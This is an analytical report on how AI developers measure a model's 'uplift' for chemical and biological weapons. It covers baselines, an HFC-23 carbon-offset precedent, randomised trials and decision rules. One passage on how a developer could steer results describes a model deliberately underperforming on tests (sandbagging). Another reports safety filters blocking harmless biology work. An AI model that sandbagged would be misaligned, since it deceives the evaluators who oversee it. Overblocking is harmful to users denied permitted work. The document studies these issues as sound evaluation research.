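The least responsible developer may also end up setting the standard for everyone. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to conclude that its own contribution is small. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic would have faced this incentive if it had kept its old commitment to pause and then relied on the exception for competitors. This is one reason they prefer the company's decision to drop the commitment openly.

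#### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, which covers security, appears to let a company assess marginal risk relative to open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The reasoning is fairly strong, since protecting a model's weights from theft achieves little if thieves can download an equally capable model for free.

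Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows such comparisons for the safety measures in Commitment 5. The argument for making them is weaker there, because a popular chatbot's users are exposed to its faults whether or not a similar model is available for download.

### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline prevents risk creep but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company that keeps to one may fall behind less careful rivals, and that companies may be unable to sustain this without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, for example, an evaluator who uses a 2021 baseline may attribute the resulting danger to the model.

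A baseline set in the past also becomes harder to recreate over time. To measure what novices could do with the tools of 2021, a developer would need search results without AI-written summaries and a web without AI-generated pages. It would also need volunteers who had not spent years learning from chatbots or losing the habit of working without them. Results from 2021 would help only if somebody had given the same task to similar people then. For a newly designed task, the developer has to estimate the baseline or use a present-day substitute.

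A fixed baseline eventually turns a counterfactual trigger into something close to a capability threshold. If the baseline success rate stays at 10% and the materiality threshold is 5 points, the rule applies to any model that lets more than 15% of novices succeed, regardless of how many could succeed today without it. As models improve, most new ones may exceed 15%, and the rule will then no longer distinguish a model that creates a new danger from one that matches a free alternative.

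A company can use different baselines for different decisions. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess risk before safeguards are applied, but could consider competitors when deciding which safeguards to require. This at least makes the danger visible before the company decides how to respond. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

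### The carbon-offset precedent

Carbon offsets show what can happen when payments depend on a baseline. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, projects in developing countries earned credits for reducing emissions and sold them to polluters in richer countries. A project was supposed to be additional, meaning it would not have happened without the scheme. The number of credits also depended on what emissions would have been without the project.

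The most controversial projects destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits (Munnings, Leard and Bento 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). A plant could claim credit for HFC-23 waste only up to 3% of its HCFC-22 output, or up to its lowest annual rate in a three-year period between 2000 and 2004 if that was lower. The rules also capped the amount of HCFC-22 that counted, based on past production.

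Under these limits, plants still had a reason to keep their waste rates high. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with a waste rate of 3% produced 300 tonnes of HFC-23, and could earn 3.51 million credits by destroying it. If the plant reduced its waste rate to 1%, it would earn only 1.17 million.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rules, analysed 163 monitoring reports from these projects. Most plants ran at or just above the highest waste rate that earned credits, although their rates had varied much more before the scheme. Two plants had much lower waste rates, down to 1.1% at one of them, during periods when they had reached their annual limit and could not earn credits. Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the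 first day of the next crediting year.

Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group, and production records cannot prove what the managers intended. The comparison with periods without credits rests on only two plants. But Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reported the same pattern in an academic journal, and the CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the scheme's board, identified the effectiveness of both caps as a major issue. The board suspended the rules for these projects in 2010. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that HFC-23 projects had received about half of all credits issued under the scheme by 2011.

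A parallel scheme in Russia had weaker oversight. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reported on research into four factories there. At one, the rate of generation of sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from about 2% to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits. Safeguards had been removed at three of the factories and had never applied at the fourth.

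The overall damage from the CDM projects is disputed. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 of them in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. They agreed that the rules created perverse incentives but found that other, more cautious rules gave plants too few credits for some real reductions. The two errors nearly cancelled out, so the projects probably had little net effect on emissions. That conclusion depends on estimates of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme.

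Munnings and colleagues distinguish two ways baselines can go wrong, both of which could affect AI rules. In moral hazard, a participant changes its behaviour to raise the baseline. A chemical plant might do this to earn more credits. An AI developer would similarly benefit from a more dangerous baseline, because its next model would appear to add less risk. It could release a poorly protected model shortly before a rule takes effect, then present a stronger model as only slightly riskier. In adverse selection, those who join are the participants the baseline already favours, such as plants with low emissions. If developers can choose their own baselines, each has a reason to pick the one that makes its model look safest.

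One remedy is to set the baseline for participants instead of letting them choose it. In *Approaches for AM0001*, the CDM Methodologies Panel considered a common waste rate of 1.0% in place of limits based on each plant's history. Carbon Market Watch had argued for a rate of at most 1%, citing the plant that reached 1.1% when it had no credits to gain, and had proposed an even lower value. An AI regulator could likewise set one baseline for all developers and measure it before announcing the rule, when no company has a reason to raise it yet.

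## How uplift studies measure what a model adds

Once a rule has a baseline, somebody has to measure what the model adds. Researchers do this with uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt the same task without it. The most reliable kind is the randomised controlled trial, which is also used to test drugs. Like any comparison of groups, it estimates only an average effect.

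Most published trials concern biology. Their results range from no detectable effect to a large one, and depend heavily on whether participants answered questions, wrote plans or worked in a laboratory.

### The steps of a trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. To keep to a defined skill level, they recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. This choice limits what the trial can show, since a model that does little for a novice may do much more for a trained biologist.

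An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of the participants to work with AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. If participants had chosen their own groups, the students most eager to use AI might also have been the most capable. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups, except for chance variation.

An uplift study has to use a substitute for the dangerous task, which nobody may attempt. Hong and colleagues set five exercises that draw on skills needed to build a virus, but they used low-risk materials and kept the exercises biologically unconnected. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and supplies they needed.

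Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before passing them on, so the scientists scored them blind, without knowing who had used a model. The participants could not be blinded, because they could tell whether they had a chatbot to use.

Finally, the researchers compared the share of participants in each group who completed all three "core" exercises. They had registered this outcome before the trial began, which prevented them from measuring many outcomes and then promoting the one with the most striking result.

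### Attack plans on paper

Earlier trials asked people to write a plan, which is cheaper and safer than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that RAND published in 2024. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The models were public versions from the summer of 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

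OpenAI also published a trial in 2024, with 50 biologists who held PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these gains was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested were far weaker than current ones.

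Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. In its trial, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter protections, but that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

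The figure of 2.53 compares scores for written plans, and a high-scoring plan can still fail. After an earlier trial, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have ruined it in practice. The company's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a 2026 trial with PhD-level biologists. Participants with a model earned 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

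### Amazon's study of four types of weapon

Gupta and colleagues, many of whom work on responsible AI at Amazon, quantified the "material uplift" in the company's safety framework and tested an unreleased model against it. They recruited 527 participants to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The study set no minimum coursework for participants planning nuclear attacks.

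The participants worked from fictional scenarios that specified the attacker, the target and the budget. Gupta and colleagues divided them into three groups of roughly equal size, balanced by previous experience with language models:

- Group A wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.
- Group B wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and then stopped.
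- Group C wrote a plan with the model on the first day and then stopped.

This design separates two kinds of help from the model. The researchers call help with creating a plan generative uplift, and they measured it by comparing Group C's plans with everything that Groups A and B wrote on the first day. They call help with improving an existing plan revisionist uplift, and they measured it by comparing Group A's second-day plans with its own first-day plans. Both matter because some attackers would start from nothing while others would already have a draft. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a study of only one would have been misleading.

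The comparison for revised plans has a weakness, however, because nobody revised a plan without the model. People often improve a draft when they return to it the next day, and this design counts any such improvement as part of the model's effect. The comparison for new plans does not have this problem.

A panel of 67 experts assessed the plans without knowing which came from people who had used the model. Each plan received four to six assessments, divided between specialists in the science and specialists in how attackers operate. The experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success.

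Gupta and colleagues counted an uplift as material if a score improved by a statistically significant amount equal to at least 10% of its range, for both new and revised plans. On a scale from 0% to 100%, for example, the average had to rise by at least 10 percentage points in both comparisons. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met these criteria.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instructions | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon |
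|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the most cautious of the experts' average estimates for plans written or revised with the model. Gupta and colleagues compared these estimates with how often real attempts had succeeded. Only the estimates for radiological plans exceeded the past success rate for delivering a weapon.

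The table also shows how a counterfactual trigger can differ from a capability threshold. Gupta and colleagues separately checked whether at least 10% of the model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, and the model passed for all four types of weapon. A rule based on the quality of a model's instructions would therefore have applied to all four types, while a rule based on material uplift would have applied to only one. For chemical weapons, 69% of the plans contained expert-level instructions, but the model did not detectably improve the science compared with a search engine. It came closer to the threshold for material uplift on the operational side of revised plans.

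After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples meant to counter the uplift the researchers found, and updated its content filters. When the company repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study's results therefore describe the model before Amazon added these protections, and Amazon set the thresholds and ran the tests itself. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimated chances of success rest only on expert judgement.

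### Biology questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and problem-solving instead of plans. They gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were split between the two conditions and typically completed one task each. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

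The paper's summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. A rule that applied above a ratio of 4 would therefore apply if it used the odds ratio but not if it compared accuracy. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. An increase from 50% to 80% multiplies the success rate by 1.6 but the odds by four.

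The effect was large by either measure. Novices with models averaged 27.7% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give novices ample time.

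The novices with models scored higher on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was a long virology problem, on which they averaged 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without models. Zhang and colleagues had given every human participant the scientific paper containing the key information, so nobody had to search for it. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. Still, it fits the idea that much of a model's value on the other tests lay in finding the right knowledge, and that people given the right document can do about as well without a model.

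### Hands-on work in a laboratory

Results from laboratories have been much weaker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a common three-day experiment with bacteria. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet.

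After a second attempt, four of the five participants with the model had succeeded. For the other group, the paper's figures imply two successes in one place and three in another. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the final results harder to interpret. With groups of five, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the researchers treat the study mainly as a lesson in how to run such trials.

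Hong and colleagues had fifteen times as many participants. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each exercise in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. The table combines these rates with the differences from Hong and colleagues' paper, in percentage points. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

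| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core exercises | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Core: cell culture | 55% | 69% | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Core: assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
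| Extension: measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

The top row shows the main result, in which five people completed all the core exercises without models and four completed them with models. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a real effect of moderate size.

Some of the other evidence favours the models. Participants with models reached the cell culture goal about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the exercises into a total of 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. Excluding people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the numbers excluded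 here were almost equal, 13 with models and 12 without.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five exercises in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical exercise 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, although fewer people with AI than without it had completed the sequence. This estimate is above 1 because the statistical model also uses the other results, and in most of those the group with AI did better.

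This was less than experts had expected. Before they knew the results, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) predicted on average that 12% of participants would complete the core exercises without models and 27% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the two groups' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

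### Why the effects are smaller in the laboratory

A model can complete a written test almost by itself, but laboratory work still requires a person to handle the cells. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. A participant who didn't understand a question could have done better by copying the model's answer.

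Scoring widens the gap further. Graders can give a high mark to a plan with nine good parts and one fatal error, but the same error in a laboratory makes the experiment fail. As Active Site points out, the chance of completing a series of tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose novices have a 60% chance of completing one task, 20% for another and 30% for a third, and that success at one does not affect the others. They will complete all three 3.6% of the time. If a model raises the chance for the easiest task to 75% and does nothing for the other two, the total rises only to 4.5%. The measured effect would be 15 percentage points in a trial of the easiest task alone, but less than one point in a trial of the whole series.

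Text is also a poor way to teach some physical skills. Biologists call know-how acquired through practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, "tacit knowledge". In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In early tests, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. There were fewer such problems with o1, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

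Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported on an analysis of transcripts from the 2025 trial by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They found that the models often gave participants incorrect advice. That fits the DNA assembly results, the one exercise in which the group with models did worse. Hong and colleagues noted that participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others but got the right ones at a similar rate.

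Lack of hands-on skill only partly explains why the novices failed, so better advice could help them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial, including on choices that the earlier models got wrong. The laboratory effect may well be larger now, but how much larger is unclear because this analysis compared the quality of advice, not the success of people who followed it.

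Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills, so security specialists may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience for protection. More than half of the novices without AI managed cell culture within eight weeks, which offers some support for this view, but the low success rates for the other core exercises count against it.

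### How a trial can mislead

#### Stand-in tasks

A stand-in task may be easier than the real one, or hard in different ways. Hong and colleagues equipped the laboratory and supplied the materials, so their trial did not test whether a novice could set one up or obtain supplies. They also simplified some exercises. A model might have helped either more or less with the parts they left out.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few people can complete without AI, since an easier task leaves little room for a model to help. Their own task turned out to be too easy. But a task can also be so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, as happened with the core exercises in the larger trial. To see where a model helps, the Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before.

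In trials of political persuasion, researchers can measure the outcome of interest directly by asking participants for their opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, whereas biologists have to measure a harmless substitute. But a change of opinion in a survey may not last or affect how anybody votes.

#### Motivation

Students paid by the hour may not behave like attackers. Hong and colleagues paid a bonus for finishing the trial but did not allow participants to study the subject outside their sessions, whereas a determined attacker could read every night for a year, with or without AI.

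In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most people who took the written tests were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results. The researchers regarded this as a safeguard against cheating, but it may also have given participants little reason to persist. If bored participants without a model gave up while those with one copied its answer, the study would overstate how much a model adds for someone who is really trying.

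#### AI in the control group

People in the control group may use AI anyway, which makes the model's effect look smaller. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate will be 15%, and the measured effect will fall from 20 percentage points to 15.

Search engines make it difficult to keep a control group from using AI because many now show AI-written answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to turn off AI summaries and tracked the use of models on the study's own platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere.

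#### Skill with the model

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a particular group of users. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in how to use AI before randomly assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of those given models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Some used the models constantly and others hardly at all, but heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone may not improve results. Between the second week and the last, participants with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without became more convinced that it would have helped.

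A model's uplift can grow after its release even if the model stays the same, because users become more skilled with practice and outside developers can build tools that make the model easier to use.

Safety filters raise a similar problem, because a trial in which the model often refuses to answer measures the filter as much as the model. Hong and colleagues used models without filters, so their results show what the models could add if the filters failed. Zhang and colleagues used models with filters, but 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

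#### Models that change during the trial

Large trials take much longer than the time between model releases. A researcher on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that four people had worked on it for over a year and that four new frontier models had appeared while it was running. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The researcher considers the trial's $1.9 million cost less of an obstacle than finding people who can run one.

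*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers use one version of a model throughout a study. Hong and colleagues instead added two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, partway through their trial. This is closer to what an attacker would do, but it means the result measures the effect of the mix of models available that summer rather than of any one model.

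The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests companies can run before each release. A company could then strengthen its safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. According to the article, this works only if the release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company could not withdraw the copies people already had.

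## Deciding from an uplift study whether a threshold is crossed

An uplift study produces an estimate with a margin of error, but a counterfactual trigger is either met or not. Suppose a developer studies a new model's uplift with 200 novices. Ten of the 100 with only the internet complete the task, compared with 18 of the 100 who also have the model. The estimated uplift is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. If the materiality threshold is 5 points, the estimate is above it but the interval includes values below it, so whether the trigger is met depends on how the rule treats uncertainty.

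### Three decision rules

Under a significance rule, obligations apply only if the uplift is statistically significant. The interval here includes zero, so they do not apply. Under a precautionary rule, obligations apply unless the trial rules out an uplift above the threshold. This rule would impose them, because the interval extends well beyond 5 points. Under an expected-harm rule, obligations apply if the harm the model is likely to add exceeds a limit. The trial alone is not enough to decide this, because it measures only the uplift.

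The first two rules can also disagree in the other direction:

| Trial | 95% interval for uplift | Significance rule | Precautionary rule, 5-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 100 people per group, 10% against 18% | −2 to 18 | Does not apply | Applies |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, all core exercises | −9.9 to 6.9 | Does not apply | Applies |
| Invented, 2,500 people per group, 10% against 13% | 1.2 to 4.8 | Applies | Does not apply |

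In the second row, the precautionary rule imposes obligations even though slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. In the third row, the significance rule imposes them for an uplift that is real but below the threshold.

Amazon's rule avoids the second problem by requiring an effect to reach a minimum size as well as statistical significance. Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all the outcomes tested. Both measures make false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss. Requiring the model to improve both new and revised plans does the same. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement, and the two chances are independent, it has a 64% chance of detecting both.

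The choice of rule determines who bears the burden of proof before release. Under a significance rule, the developer gets the benefit of the doubt and has little reason to pay for a large trial, whereas a precautionary rule requires a large trial to escape the obligations. Suppose the threshold is a 5-point uplift and 5% of novices succeed without a model. If the model adds nothing, the developer needs about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift. If the model adds 4 points, the developer needs about 10,000 in each group. A strict precautionary rule would therefore impose obligations on many models that are below the threshold.

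### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a comparison of two success rates, p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

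| Rise in success rate | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,490 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% to 25% | 50 | 80 |

The last column uses the stricter significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. That level is sensible for a scientific journal, but in a safety rule that applies only when uplift is significant, it would make dangerous models harder to catch.

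No published biology trial has had anywhere near 430 people per group. The largest laboratory trial had 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, which gave it about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. It could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to about 20% or more. The Los Alamos pilot had five people per group, so even one success in one group and four in the other would not have been statistically significant.

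Many trials score written plans instead of recording success or failure. Scores give more information per person, so the figure of 430 does not apply directly to these trials. Amazon's study had 35 to 49 people in each group for each type of weapon. For chemical weapons, its comparison of new plans had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), before the correction for multiple tests. The study could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

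A null result from a small trial shows that a very large effect is unlikely, but not that the effect is zero. The interval is more informative than the null result alone. In the laboratory trial, the interval counts against a rise from 6.6% to 30% in the share of people who complete the core exercises, but is compatible with a doubling.

Significant results from small trials can also mislead by overstating the effect. Suppose a model raises the true success rate from 5% to 10%, and four of 76 people succeed without it. The difference is then significant only if at least 12 of 77 people succeed with it, a gap of about 10 percentage points, or twice the true effect. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

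### From uplift to expected harm

Even a precise estimate of uplift is not an estimate of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* uses "uplift" for both the boost in capability and the additional harm AI caused.

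A simple risk model multiplies four terms:

*extra expected harm = attempts × uplift × chance of overcoming the other obstacles × harm per successful attack*

Suppose 50 people a year attempt an attack, and the model adds 8 percentage points to their chance of completing the step that the trial tested. Those who complete it each have a 1% chance of also obtaining materials, avoiding the police and delivering the weapon. A successful attack kills 1,000 people. The extra expected harm is 50 × 0.08 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 40 deaths a year. If the limit is 10 deaths a year, the obligations apply. With the same trial result but only 10 people a year making the attempt, the extra expected harm is 8 deaths a year and the obligations don't apply.

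The formula assumes that the model changes only one term, but the model might also encourage more people to try or help attackers with the other obstacles. An uplift trial cannot measure whether more people would try, because the researchers recruit the participants. In this example, if the novices' success rate still rose from 10% to 18% and the model also doubled either the number of attempts or the chance of overcoming the other obstacles, the extra harm would be 130 deaths instead of 40. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing work on AI risk for tending to overlook such dependencies.

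Past plots give some idea of how much the other obstacles matter. Gupta and colleagues cite a database with 387 chemical plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent. They used one in 214 of these plots, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 involved the use of an agent and none caused that many casualties. These records are a weak guide to an attack that would be the first of its kind, and they cannot show how many more people would try if attacks became easier.

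Amazon used past success rates to set limits for its experts' estimates of success. The limits for delivering a weapon matched those rates, at 55% for chemical plans and 7% for radiological ones. A radiological plan with an 8% chance of success would therefore exceed its limit, while a chemical plan with a 50% chance would not. Such limits can show whether plans look better than past attempts, but not which plans are more dangerous.

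The calculation should also account for safeguards, which may not work as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. An uplift estimate that assumed the filters were always on would have been too low for those chats.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This system would put the expected-harm rule into practice, but someone would still have to estimate the number of attackers, and a developer could change the result substantially by changing that one estimate.

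### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections before establishing that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic later explained that, as test results improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It had been able to rule this out for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

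The protections included filters that monitor conversations in real time, rewards for people who find ways past them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company could remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Being able to reverse the decision made it easier to justify on weak evidence. Acting early also gave Anthropic time to test and refine the protections before they were needed.

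Anthropic continued to reason this way in 2026. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on the model's tests, published with its release), Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and "conservatively treated" its models as having passed it. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but still restricted access to some biology research that could be misused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar decision. OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

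The judgement on novel weapons rested mainly on experts' opinions. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, specialists and general biologists all wrote plans with the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise had no control group to check this.

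Precautionary safeguards can block legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut blocked biology requests by about 85% because its filters were stopping too much harmless work. The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker.

### How a developer could steer the result

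A developer that runs its own trial makes many choices that affect the result, and most of them have an innocent explanation:

- **Participants.** A developer can recruit people whom the model is unlikely to help. Amazon excluded people with more than modest training, partly because their existing skill would supposedly inflate the measured effect. Random assignment should prevent that, since both groups would contain skilled people. Amazon's other reason is better: its framework concerns people who could not otherwise pose a threat.
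- **Task difficulty.** A developer can choose a task so easy or so hard that the groups look alike whatever the model adds.
- **Scoring.** Under a significance rule with a Bonferroni correction, adding irrelevant outcomes makes uplift harder to establish. With 50 outcomes instead of one, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 940 people per group instead of 430.
- **Stopping time.** A developer can end a trial before it has enough participants to detect anything. Under a precautionary rule, it can instead keep checking the results and stop as soon as the interval happens to fall below the threshold.
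- **The model's performance.** A developer can test a version that refuses questions or has too little time to work. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model can underperform without any intent to mislead. Anthropic found that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training occasionally refused or did poorly on biology tasks, though the company believed this had little effect on its conclusions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimated that the human participants in a test of biological design had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it was.

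Advance registration fixes the main outcome and the stopping time if somebody checks the registered plan against the published results. But a developer can register a 20-person trial that is almost certain to find nothing, so a regulator could also require a minimum precision. If the success rates are 5% and 10%, a trial needs about 210 people in each group to give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that is no wider than 10 percentage points.

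A company also has to decide beforehand what results would count as crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher score would have changed its mind. One of the scores was the graders' estimate that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also changed its definition of this threshold during 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026). A company may have good reasons to revise a definition, but each revision makes it harder to compare one model's result with the next.

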